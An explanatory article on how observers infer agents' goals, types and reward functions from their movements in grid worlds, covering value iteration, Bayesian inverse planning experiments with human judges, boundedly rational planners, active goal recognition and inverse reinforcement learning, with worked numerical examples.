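# Inferring agents' goals and types from their movements in grid worlds

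## What the observer sees and what it has to infer

Goal inference is the problem of using an agent's behavior to work out what it is trying to achieve. People do this constantly with one another, and researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence have built programs that do it too. Much of their work uses grid worlds, which are small simulated environments of square cells where an agent, usually a program, moves one cell at a time among walls and objects. The observer watches the agent and draws conclusions about it, and may be a person, an algorithm or a neural network.

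In *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), a typical grid has 11 × 11 cells, with up to four walls and four coloured objects in random places. The agent consumes an object by walking onto it, which ends the episode. Suppose an agent starts two moves from the green object, walks past it, goes round a wall and finishes on the orange object, fourteen moves from where it began. What can an observer learn from that path?

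The agent probably wants the orange object, but this inference assumes three things the observer has not seen: that the agent knew the green object was there, that it prefers to avoid unnecessary moves, and that it chooses its moves based on where they lead. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the same fourteen moves support a different conclusion.

### States, policies and rewards

Researchers usually describe a grid world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the simplest grids, the state is just the agent's cell. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an n × n grid this way, with four actions (up, down, left, right). Its transitions are deterministic,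 so the agent moves to the next cell if that cell is open and stays put if it is a wall. Rabinowitz and colleagues include a fifth action, staying still. The recorded sequence of states and actions is the agent's trajectory.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Reward, a number the agent receives for what it does, determines which policies are better. In the grid with the four objects, each object gives a particular agent a reward between 0 and 1, every move carries a penalty of 0.01, and walking into a wall carries a penalty of 0.05. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. When γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward, and only the penalty for each move gives the agent a reason to hurry. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on.

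Rabinowitz and colleagues treat the reward function, the discount factor and the field of view as properties of the agent rather than the environment, whereas textbooks make the reward function part of the MDP. This suits the observer's problem because two agents in the same cell of the same grid can have different goals. Their observer sees every state and action, but not the reward function, the policy, or even a label identifying which agent it is watching.

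An agent has partial observability when it perceives only part of the state, such as a small window of cells around itself, and must act on beliefs about the rest. The observer's view can also be limited. In the grid world of *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), the observer learns the agent's position only when the agent is inside the observer's field of view, and otherwise receives a "not observed" signal.

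### How a planner turns rewards into a path

To reason backwards from a path, an observer needs some idea of how the agent produced it. The standard assumption is that the agent used a planner, an algorithm that takes the grid and the rewards and computes the best policy. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave their goal-directed agents a planner called value iteration, which is simple enough to run by hand.

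In a corridor of five cells, for example, a green object sits at the left end and an orange object at the right end, with cells 1, 2 and 3 between them. The agent starts in cell 1, next to the green object. Orange is worth 0.9 to it and green 0.1, each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). On each turn the agent must step left or right until it takes an object.

Value iteration begins with a guess, here zero everywhere, and then sweeps through the cells, replacing each value with the best the agent could do by taking one step and collecting the old value of the cell it lands in:

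V(s) ← max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

where s′ is the cell that action a leads to. On the first sweep cell 3 gets 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89, because the orange object is one step away. Cell 1 gets 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 from the green object. Cell 2 touches neither object and gets −0.01, the bare cost of a move.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After sweep 1 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.89 |
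| After sweep 2 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| After sweep 3 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The orange reward spreads back one cell per sweep. After two sweeps it has not reached cell 1, so stepping left to the green object still looks best there. It reaches cell 1 on the third sweep, and a fourth changes nothing. In the textbook treatment in *RL value iteration*, the sweeps likewise stop once a whole sweep changes the values by less than a small threshold, and the policy is then the best action in each cell. Here that action is to step right everywhere, so the agent walks away from the green object to the orange one.

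If the step cost rises to 0.5 and the tastes stay the same, going right from cell 1 brings 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, and going left brings 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Both are losses, but the step cost keeps adding up until the agent takes an object, so it takes the green one, which it hardly values, to end the episode. If it starts in cell 2, equally far from both objects, it heads for orange again.

More generally, an optimal agent with γ = 1 passes a near object for a far one when

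reward of far object − reward of near object > step cost × extra moves

and that inequality is about all the detour can establish. In the opening example the extra distance is twelve moves. At a step cost of 0.01 those moves cost 0.12, so the watcher learns that orange is worth at least 0.12 more than green to this agent. At a step cost of 0.5 the detour could not have happened at all, since no gap between rewards of 0 to 1 would pay for even two extra moves. The everyday version in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* is a colleague who walks three blocks to a fancy café when there is a free coffee machine in the office. Onlookers conclude that she cares a lot about coffee, and they can do so only because they have a fair idea of what walking three blocks costs her.

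### Four questions about one path

"What does the agent want?" runs together four questions that need different evidence.

The observer has to infer which goal the agent is pursuing by picking one from a list of candidate outcomes, such as the four objects. It assumes that the agent has a goal and that the goal is on the list.

The observer has to infer more to identify the agent's reward function, because a reward function assigns a value to every outcome and so determines what the agent would do in other layouts. Suppose one agent values orange at 0.6 and green at 0.4, and another values them at 0.9 and 0.1. If each move subtracts 0.01 from the reward, both will go twelve extra moves for orange. If orange is 25 moves further away than green, the detour subtracts 0.25, which is more than the first agent's gap of 0.2, so the first agent goes to green while the second still goes to orange.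 One path rarely distinguishes between such agents, and several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well.

The observer has to infer the agent's type, or species, which is a class of agents that share a way of choosing actions, a field of view or a cost structure. Individuals of the same type may want different things. The agent that walked past the green object might be a far-sighted planner with a strong preference for orange, or it might belong to a type that sees only the cells next to it and have missed the green object. The observer can also be misled by costs it doesn't know. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, the agent plans an optimal path over a private map of costs, and the route looks clumsy to an observer without that map.

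The observer has to infer whether the behaviour has a goal at all, and orderly movement isn't enough to show that it does. Rabinowitz and colleagues built random agents that have no reward function. Each chooses among five actions with fixed probabilities, which are the same in every cell, whatever is nearby. Some of these agents almost always move left. They are very easy to predict but have no goal, and they would keep moving left even if their supposed target were on their right.

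Conversely, a goal-directed agent's moves can be hard to predict. When several moves are equally good, the goal-directed agents in the same study choose among them at random. An agent whose object lies five cells up and five cells to the right across open ground has 252 shortest paths, and for most of the way even an observer who knows its goal can predict the next move no better than a coin toss. In this literature, "random" therefore means that an agent's choices don't depend on the state, whether or not they are easy to predict.

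Researchers use the word "goal" loosely. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment called "arbitrary goal with random agents", in which the agents are supposed to obtain one of four coloured objects within 31 steps but have no reward function. Such an agent may well end up on an object, but it doesn't take the objects into account when choosing its moves.

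Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent which keeps failing to reach a target may have that goal but lack the ability to get there.

### Bayes' rule for an observer

All four questions have the same logical form. The observer has some hypotheses about the agent and has to decide how far to believe each one after seeing what the agent did. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(h | actions) ∝ P(h) × P(a₁ | s₁, h) × P(a₂ | s₂, h) × …

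P(h) is the prior, the observer's confidence in hypothesis h before seeing anything. Each of the other factors is the probability that an agent fitting h would take the observed action in the state it was in, and the product of these factors is the likelihood. The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses sum to one.

In the earlier corridor with the low step cost, an observer considers three hypotheses: the agent seeks orange, it seeks green, or it moves at random, stepping right 90% of the time wherever it is. A seeker makes the better move 90% of the time and the worse one otherwise. (Most published models instead use a softmax rule, in which an action is more probable the higher its value.) The prior is 45% for each seeker and 10% for the random agent. The agent starts in cell 1 and steps right three times.

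The likelihood of the three steps is 0.9³ = 0.729 under the orange hypothesis, 0.1³ = 0.001 under the green one, and 0.729 for the right-mover. The posterior is about 82% for the orange-seeker, 18% for the right-mover and 0.1% for the green-seeker. If the agent wants one of the objects, it is almost certainly the orange one. But the three steps don't show whether it wants an object at all, since the odds between the orange-seeker and the right-mover are still 4.5 to 1, the same as in the prior.

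What an observer can infer from a path depends heavily on the grid. More observations of the same kind would not help here, but a different layout would. If the two objects were swapped and the agent started in cell 2, a single step to the left would multiply those odds by nine, to about 40 to 1.

It also depends on how much of the path the observer has seen, since early moves often lie on good routes to several objects. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares four learned observers. The most accurate named the right goal 14% of the time after seeing a tenth of the path and 59% after seeing nine tenths. Ambiguous paths cannot explain all the remaining errors. All four observers did slightly worse with the complete path than with nine tenths of it, and an ideal Bayesian observer should not, on average, lose accuracy by seeing more.

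The rule does not specify where the prior and the likelihood come from. Some researchers write them by hand, as in the corridor example. Others train a network to learn them by observing many agents, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did with their neural observer, ToMnet.

### Two traditions, one inference

Psychologists came to this problem through theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others and to predict behaviour from them. Mao and colleagues give the example of someone who walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it again. We see only his actions, but we infer that he is hungry and looking for food. Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, summarises evidence that people make such inferences by assuming that others maximise reward minus cost, and that even children can work out preferences on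 that assumption. If so, an observer can use a model of how people plan to work out which goal would produce the observed actions, a method called inverse planning. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, models of this kind can closely match people's judgements about others' beliefs, preferences and costs.

Computer scientists came to goal inference from reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, trace the name to Stuart Russell, who defined the task as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs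 if needed, and a model of the environment if there is one. A machine can then adopt the reward function it infers from a person, which may be safer than having a programmer write one out and forget something.

Jara-Ettinger argues that the two traditions are working on the same inference, but the fit is not perfect. He notes that researchers disagree about whether a reward function corresponds to a goal, a desire, or an intention tied to a particular context in a mind. Beliefs also matter more in theory of mind, where an observer may need to infer that the agent is heading for a place where it wrongly thinks the object is.

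### Why researchers use grids

The computational models of theory of mind that *Towards a computational model for higher orders of Theory of Mind* describes all run in grid worlds. In a grid world, the experimenter writes the agent's reward function, so she can check the observer's answer against it. With a real person walking down a street, she could only ask, and people do not always know or say what they were after. In a grid she can also compute the best path, as in the corridor, and measure how far the agent strayed from it. And she can change one thing at a time, for example by moving a wall or swapping two objects.

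Letting the agent see the whole grid gives the experimenter further control. Arghal and colleagues chose full observability partly because it removes the effects of memory, uncertain beliefs and the need to explore. They had also found that agents built on language models, including frontier ones, did badly in partially observable grids and repeatedly retraced their steps, which made it hard to tell whether an agent was navigating poorly or not pursuing the goal.

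The disadvantage of grid worlds is their lack of realism. Rabinowitz and colleagues say that they picked them for simplicity and ease of control and that they expect their constructions to carry over to richer settings, but their experiments did not test this. The experimenter knows the true goal of a planner with a written reward function. For an agent that learned its policy by reinforcement learning, the experimenter knows only the reward used in training, and for a language model, only the instruction in the prompt. The observer then also has to find out whether the agent has made that reward or instruction its goal.

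## Inferring a goal by inverting a planner: the maze experiments with human judges

An observer who uses Bayes' rule has to know how probable each move is under each goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) derived these probabilities from a planner instead of stipulating them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people the same animations they gave their models, and measured how closely people and models agreed about where the agent was going.

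### From action values to odds

For each candidate goal, the observer runs a planner and gets the value of every action in every cell for an agent that wants that goal. In the 2009 mazes this value is the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal. The observer turns the values into probabilities with a softmax:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

Here Q_g(s, a) is the value of action a in cell s for an agent with goal g, and the sum runs over all the actions available in that cell. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally probable, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. The observer uses the probabilities of the observed actions in Bayes' rule.

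Take a corridor with object A at one end and object B at the other. Each step costs c, and the agent can only step left or right. If A is d steps away, an A-seeker that steps towards it will pay dc in total. If it steps away it will pay (d + 2)c, because it wastes one step and needs another to undo it. The distance d cancels in the softmax, which leaves

P(step towards A | wants A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βc))

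P(step towards A | wants B) = 1 / (1 + exp(2βc))

Each step towards A multiplies the odds for A over B by exp(2βc), the ratio of the step's probability under goal A to its probability under goal B. With β = 1, three steps multiply the odds by about 403 if c = 1, but only by about 1.8 if c = 0.1. If the two goals were equally likely at the start, an observer who assumes c = 1 is now almost certain of A, while one who assumes c = 0.1 gives it a probability of about 65%.

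β and c enter only as a product. An agent with β = 10 and c = 0.1 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and c = 1, and watching for longer doesn't help. A long record of an agent whose goal is known would show how often it steps the wrong way, which is 12% of the time when βc = 1 and 45% when βc = 0.1. That frequency fixes βc and nothing else, so an observer who sees an agent dither can't tell whether it is careless or whether steps are cheap for it. (The seekers in the earlier corridor, who made the better move 90% of the time, had a βc of about 1.1.)

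To separate the two, the observer must already know how much something is worth to the agent. If it knows that orange is worth 0.5 more than green, the detour length at which the agent stops choosing orange gives c, and how sharply the agent's choices change around that length gives β.

Baker and colleagues didn't need to separate β from the scale of the costs. They set the costs only up to a constant factor, at 1 for a straight move and √2 for a diagonal one, and let the fitted β account for the scale. Their values of β therefore don't carry over to grids with differently scaled costs. A β of 2 makes an agent fairly careful when a step costs 1. In a grid like the one Rabinowitz and colleagues used, where a step costs 0.01, the same β would make an agent in a corridor move almost at random.

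### Aliens in a maze

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a small circle move across a grid of 17 × 9 cells, leaving a trail. Three cells were marked A, B and C. A and B were always in the two right-hand corners, and C was in one of four places. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, unbroken in some mazes and with a gap in others. The experimenters told participants that the circles were intelligent aliens that couldn't pass through walls, and that each was heading for a goal.

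Each of the 99 animations paused partway, for example after 7 or 11 steps. The participant picked the most likely goal and then rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale. The researchers rescaled each participant's ratings to sum to one and averaged them across participants.

When the wall is unbroken, an alien going round the top of it is on the shortest route to both A and B, and people divided their ratings about evenly between the two. When the wall has a gap, the same moves are evidence against B, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap. The model makes this inference without a special rule. Its planner computes that the route to B through the gap is shorter, so going round has a low probability if the goal is B.

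Baker and colleagues compared four models. In the simplest, the alien has one fixed goal and every detour is noise. In the second, the goal can switch after any move with some probability. The third allows the alien a subgoal on the way to its final goal, like someone who stops at the market on the way home. The fourth is a motion heuristic, which looks only at the latest move and guesses the object the alien moved towards. These are the correlations with people's average judgements, cross-validated so that models with more parameters get no unfair advantage:

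| What people judged | People | Fixed goal | Switching goals | Subgoals | Motion heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal at the pause | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| The goal at an earlier point | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| The route from a new start | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

A high correlation, such as the motion heuristic's 0.96 in the first row, can mean little here because the latest move points at the goal on most of these paths. A model that ignores the rest of the path therefore does nearly as well as one that plans. The models' predictions diverge on a small group of trials in mazes with a gap, after steps 10 and 11. In some of these trials, the alien had gone round the wall, and its latest moves fitted A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B because they remembered that the alien had ignored the gap, while the heuristic rated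 the two about equal. When the alien then turned towards B, people changed their minds at once, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A. Only the switching model matched people in both cases.

The best-fitting β also differed between models, even on the same ratings of the same paths. It was 2 for the switching model and 0.5 for the fixed-goal model. When a model can explain detours only as noise, its fitted β is lower. So a low fitted β may mean that the observer's idea of a goal is too simple rather than that the agent is careless.

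The second experiment used 95 animations made from the same paths. Participants saw the whole path and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at a marked earlier point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models matched these judgments poorly because they infer one final goal for the whole path, whereas people's answers changed depending on which point was marked.

In the third experiment, people saw the same alien walk to the same visible goal up to four times from different starting points. They then rated whether it would take a direct route or a detour from a new start. If it had kept passing through the same out-of-the-way cell, people expected it to do so again, and more strongly after longer detours and more examples. They did not expect this if the earlier path had bent to get around a wall. The subgoal model reproduced these judgments because each wasted step makes it less likely that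 the alien has a simple goal. The switching model could explain the detours only as changes of goal, so it predicted that the alien would keep changing its goal.

No model does best in all three rows of the table. Baker and colleagues suggested that people infer the kind of goal as well as the goal itself, and they calculated how probable the full set of paths in each experiment was under each model. The paths were most probable under the switching-goals model in the first two experiments and under the subgoals model in the third, and these are also the models that do best in the table. This fits their suggestion but doesn't show that people make this calculation.

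All the figures measure how closely the models agreed with people, not whether either was right. The researchers made the aliens' paths themselves, by choosing a destination and a way past the wall, rather than generating them with a planner.

### What the agent expected to find

Unlike the aliens, who could see the whole maze, the agent in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) sees only part of his grid. He is a hungry student who leaves his office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese or Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind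 the building, although there is none in the scene.

To reach that conclusion, the observer needs to model the student's beliefs. The student assigns a probability to each thing that might be in the hidden spot, plans using those probabilities, and updates them when he sees the spot. This makes him an agent in a partially observable MDP. The observer considers many combinations of initial beliefs and tastes, and calculates the probability of the walk under each. Every action subtracts 1 from the student's total reward, and eating at a truck adds between −20 and 100. Fixing the amount per action at 1 sets the scale of the rewards, which the earlier mazes had left open, so the student's liking for a truck can be expressed in steps.

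Sixteen people rated the student's tastes and his initial beliefs. The model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.90 for tastes and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.11 for a version in which the student always knows where every truck is. Many of the model's worst errors came from a handful of scenarios in which the student took a longer route to look at the hidden spot when a shorter one was open. People still rated his tastes and beliefs in these scenarios, although no combination of the two explains the detour.

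Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, left out those scenarios, included paths that stop midway, and got 0.91 and 0.78. The study is probably not an independent replication, because both papers describe 78 scenarios and 17 participants, six women and eleven men, with one man excluded for not understanding the instructions.

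The later paper adds a comparison with a model in which walking carries no penalty. This model's correlation with human judgments was 0.75 for tastes but only 0.10 for beliefs. Without a penalty, a student who has no idea what is behind the building loses nothing by looking, so his detour is hardly evidence that he expected to find the Mexican truck there.

A motion heuristic again did well. It matched people's belief ratings as well as the full model did (0.77), though it did worse than the model on tastes (0.62). But its ten weights were fitted to these ratings, and it did less well in a second experiment with 176 new participants. These participants couldn't see the food carts and had to infer the carts' locations from the walker's path. The walker prefers Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and the Afghan and Burmese carts may be closed. In one example, he sees the north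 spot, walks until he can see the west spot, then returns to the north spot and eats there.

People overwhelmingly put the Burmese cart in the north, the Afghan in the west and the Colombian in the east, and the agent's path supports this answer. If the north cart had been Afghan, he wouldn't have left it. If the west cart had been Colombian, the Afghan one would have been in the east and he would have gone on to check. So the Afghan cart was in the west, and it was closed. The full model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the heuristic (now with 48 fitted weights) and 0.46 for the model that ignored the effort of walking. The researchers hadn't designed the full model for this task, so this is the best evidence in the series that people do something like inverse planning.

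### Agents that plan badly

A softmax agent computes the exact value of every action but sometimes chooses a worse one at random. People more often make mistakes because they don't think far enough ahead, and then deliberately carry out a poor plan.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built an observer that accounts for planning mistakes. One of their test grids has locked doors, single-use keys and three gems. In one case, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, when it should first have collected two more keys, and it can no longer reach the gem. Their observer still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, whereas an observer that assumed perfect planning would take the move as strong evidence that it didn't.

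In the model, the agent randomly draws a limit on how many states it will examine before it stops searching. It searches within that limit using a noisy version of A*, an algorithm that explores the most promising states first. It then follows the partial plan it has found, and plans again when the plan runs out. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and after every move it shifts weight towards the guesses that fit the agent's movements. It extends a guessed plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it never has to solve the whole grid for every goal in advance.

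In a pilot study, eight people judged ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the limited-planning observer's and 0.51 with a softmax observer's. On one path, the agent picked up a key, then turned back for another that it needed to reach the blue gem. People's judgements and the limited-planning observer's shifted from the yellow gem to the blue one. The softmax observer's continued to favour yellow, because its model could explain the walk back as a series of random errors.

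The limited-planning observer's advantage is less clear in naming the correct goal. In the grid with the gems, it ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases both a quarter and three quarters of the way along the path. The softmax observer rose from 44% to 80% between those points, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had given it the states the agent would visit, which no real observer would know in advance. Even with this help, it gave the true gem an average probability of only 0.42 at the three-quarter mark, compared with 0.33 for a blind guess among three gems.

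Some of that lack of confidence probably comes from the scale of the reward relative to β. The softmax observer used β = 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward only at the goal. If that reward is 1, then for an agent ten moves from a gem, wasting two moves lowers the value from about 0.35 to 0.28. In a corridor, a step towards the gem would multiply the odds in favour of that gem by less than 1.1. A larger β would have made the same observer more confident, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better model of planning from that of a better setting of β.

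### An observer that has to go and look

All the observers so far watch the agent's whole path. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, the observer sees only the unobstructed cells in a 5 × 5 patch in front of it, and has to move around the grid to find the agent. It keeps a probability for every combination of the agent's position and goal. Each turn, it updates these probabilities by predicting where an agent with each goal would probably move next, then corrects them using what it sees.

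Not seeing the agent is also evidence about its goal. Suppose green and purple are equally likely, and by now 90% of agents heading for green would be in view, but no agent heading for purple would be. If no agent is in view, the probability of green falls from 50% to 9%. The cell the agent is most likely to cross can be a poor place to watch, because if it lies on the way to both goals, seeing the agent there doesn't help distinguish between them.

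The tests used grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, three candidate goals, and 50 episodes in each of six settings. Given identical observations, the observer that learned from empty views did better in every setting than a method that ignored them. (That method multiplies β by the extra cost of the agent's route, so it can't separate the two either.)

Moving toward the agent's most probable position was a simple rule that worked well. An observer following it finished with a probability above one half on the true goal in 82% of episodes in the small grid with the agent starting three cells away, and in 60% in the large grid with the agent starting ten cells away. A more principled observer searched ahead for moves that would reduce its uncertainty. In the large grid, it beat the simple rule by 86% to 80% when the agent started close by, but managed only 30% when the agent started ten cells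 away. Its search in large grids reached about four steps ahead, which was often too short to include any sighting of the agent.

### The parts written by hand

In all of this work, a researcher writes the planner and the list of candidate goals, so the observer may succeed because it has already been given most of the answer. Baker and colleagues raised a version of this objection in 2009, because their models had the aliens' cost function and rules of movement, which participants never received. They replied that people already have such expectations, citing studies in which infants expect shapes on a screen to take efficient routes, but they agreed that the assumption should be tested directly. The experimenters had also told participants that the circles were agents with goals.

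Despite this objection, a roughly correct planner seems to be enough when there are only three goals to choose from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their observer on agents that didn't plan in the way it assumed. In the grid with the gems, it identified the right goal three quarters of the way along the path in 73% of cases when its assumptions were correct. It did so in 80% of cases for optimal agents, 79% for paths made by five people, 58% for agents with softmax noise and 53% for agents that gave up searching much sooner than it assumed. The observer in the active study was wrong about its agent too, since its model left out the agent's private costs. A hand-written planner also lets the observer handle a new maze, such as one with a gap in the wall, without having seen anyone walk through it.

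The list of goals is a more serious problem, because a goal that isn't on it has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. Suppose the agent in the corridor, with β = 1 and c = 1, takes three steps towards A and then stops for good one cell short of it, because its goal was that cell, which isn't on the list. Standing still has the same penalty c as a step and is equally wasteful for an A-seeker and a B-seeker, so the odds stay at 403 to 1 for A however long the agent stands there.

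One remedy is to consider more candidate goals. The subgoal model in the third maze experiment allowed any cell to be a goal or a subgoal, visible or not. But a rich enough set of subgoals can fit any path, so the prior has to penalise complicated goals, and the modeller has to choose how heavily. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the restriction to a finite set of goals as a limitation of their own work.

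The observer can at least detect that something is wrong if it checks how probable the path is under its best hypothesis, as well as which hypothesis is most probable. An agent seeking either object would stand still in that corridor for ten turns with a probability of less than one in a million, which is reason enough to consider that it has another goal or is a device with no goal.

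## Recovering rewards from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning in a small grid

The observers in the maze experiments chose between a few goals that a researcher had listed in advance. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer instead looks for a reward function that assigns a number to every cell, so the inferred goal can be a cell that nobody had thought of.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 and tried them on a 5 × 5 grid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a code repository by Shaz-5 that repeats their tests, describes the task. The agent starts in the lower-left corner, heads for the upper-right corner and stays there. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The observer knows the agent's complete policy and the probability of every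 outcome of every move, and must work out the reward. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, only one cell had a reward.

### Which rewards fit a policy

A policy is optimal if no other action has a higher value in any cell. Ng and Russell turned this into a condition on the reward:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

R is the list of cell rewards. P₁ holds the probabilities of moving from each cell to every other cell when the agent follows the policy, and Pₐ holds the corresponding probabilities for action a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each cell under the policy. The condition therefore requires that the policy's move lead to cells at least as valuable, on average, as those any other move would reach.

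A row of three cells is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the agent always steps right, and keeps pushing against the wall once it reaches cell 3. On every turn it collects the reward of the cell it is in, and γ is 0.9. Cell 3 is then worth 10R₃, cell 2 is worth R₂ + 9R₃, and cell 1 is worth R₁ + 0.9R₂ + 8.1R₃. The condition comes down to two inequalities:

R₃ ≥ R₂ and R₁ ≤ 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₃

Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the three cells satisfy both. So do −1, −1 and 0, in which case the agent doesn't value cell 3 and is only avoiding the other two. Zero everywhere also works, because every policy then earns the same reward and is therefore optimal. This makes the zero reward a correct answer to every problem of this kind. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the same is true of any other constant reward.

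Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the rewards that fit. They used a linear programme, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. For each cell, they calculated a margin, the value of the cell the policy leads to minus the value of the cell the next-best action leads to. The programme maximises the sum of these margins minus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The margins favour rewards that make a wrong move much worse than the policy's move, and the penalty favours rewards that are zero in most cells. A cap on the size of each reward keeps the margins from growing without limit.

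In the row of three cells the margins add up to 3.8R₃ − 1.8R₂ − 2R₁. With a cap of 1, the programme selects these rewards:

| Penalty λ | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent behaves the same way in all four rows. Only λ, which the researcher chooses, changes. Fischer suggests setting λ just below the point at which the whole reward becomes zero, since this gives the simplest reward that still explains some of the behaviour.

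The 5 × 5 grid shows the same pattern. As The Gradient reports, Ng and Russell's recovered reward became simpler as they raised λ, and Shaz-5's run produced a reward close to the true one. The true reward sat in a single cell, and the penalty favours rewards that sit in few cells, so this was an easy case for the method. If the true rewards in the row of three had been −1, −1 and 0, no value of λ would have recovered them.

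An observer seldom knows the agent's complete policy. For cases where only trajectories are available, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the agent's position. Their algorithm starts with random weights. It finds the best policy for the current weights and adds it to a collection. It then changes the weights so that the observed behaviour earns more reward than the policies in the collection, by as wide a margin as possible, and repeats.

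### Rewards that behave identically

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change what an optimal agent does, because the ranking of its options stays the same. For a softmax agent, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless, as long as the agent can't end the episode early.

Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. It assigns each cell s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

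γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the original rewards in the row of three are 0, 0 and 1, and that cell 2 has a potential of 10 and the other cells have a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Cell 2 to cell 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0 | −10 |
| Cell 3 to cell 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Stay in cell 3 | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under the rewards in the last column is still to go to cell 3 and stay there, although those rewards suggest a strong preference for cell 2. The agent gains 9 by entering cell 2 and loses 10 when it leaves on the next turn, and at γ = 0.9 a loss of 10 one turn from now is worth 9 now. Along any path, the discounted extra amounts add up to −Φ of the starting cell. Every action available in a cell therefore gains or loses the same amount. That amount also cancels in the softmax, so even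 an endless record of a noisy agent's choices would not show which column holds its rewards.

More data doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity. *Gridworld navigation*, from the documentation of the econirl software package, simulates 500 agents for 20 periods each on an 8 × 8 grid, with a reward made of three weights. The agents' choices still identify only one direction of contrast between the actions.

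### Spreading belief over rewards

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping all the candidate rewards and giving each one a probability. Their method, Bayesian IRL, uses the same kind of softmax likelihood as the maze models, with a reward function in place of a goal:

P(R | path) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aₜ | sₜ, R), where P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a; R))

Q* is the value of taking an action and then acting optimally for R. The zero reward then needs no special rule. If the reward is zero everywhere, the agent should step left as often as right, so ten steps to the right in a row have a probability of about one in a thousand. Under the rewards 0, 0 and 1, with β = 1 and a start in cell 1, the same ten steps are about 39 times more probable.

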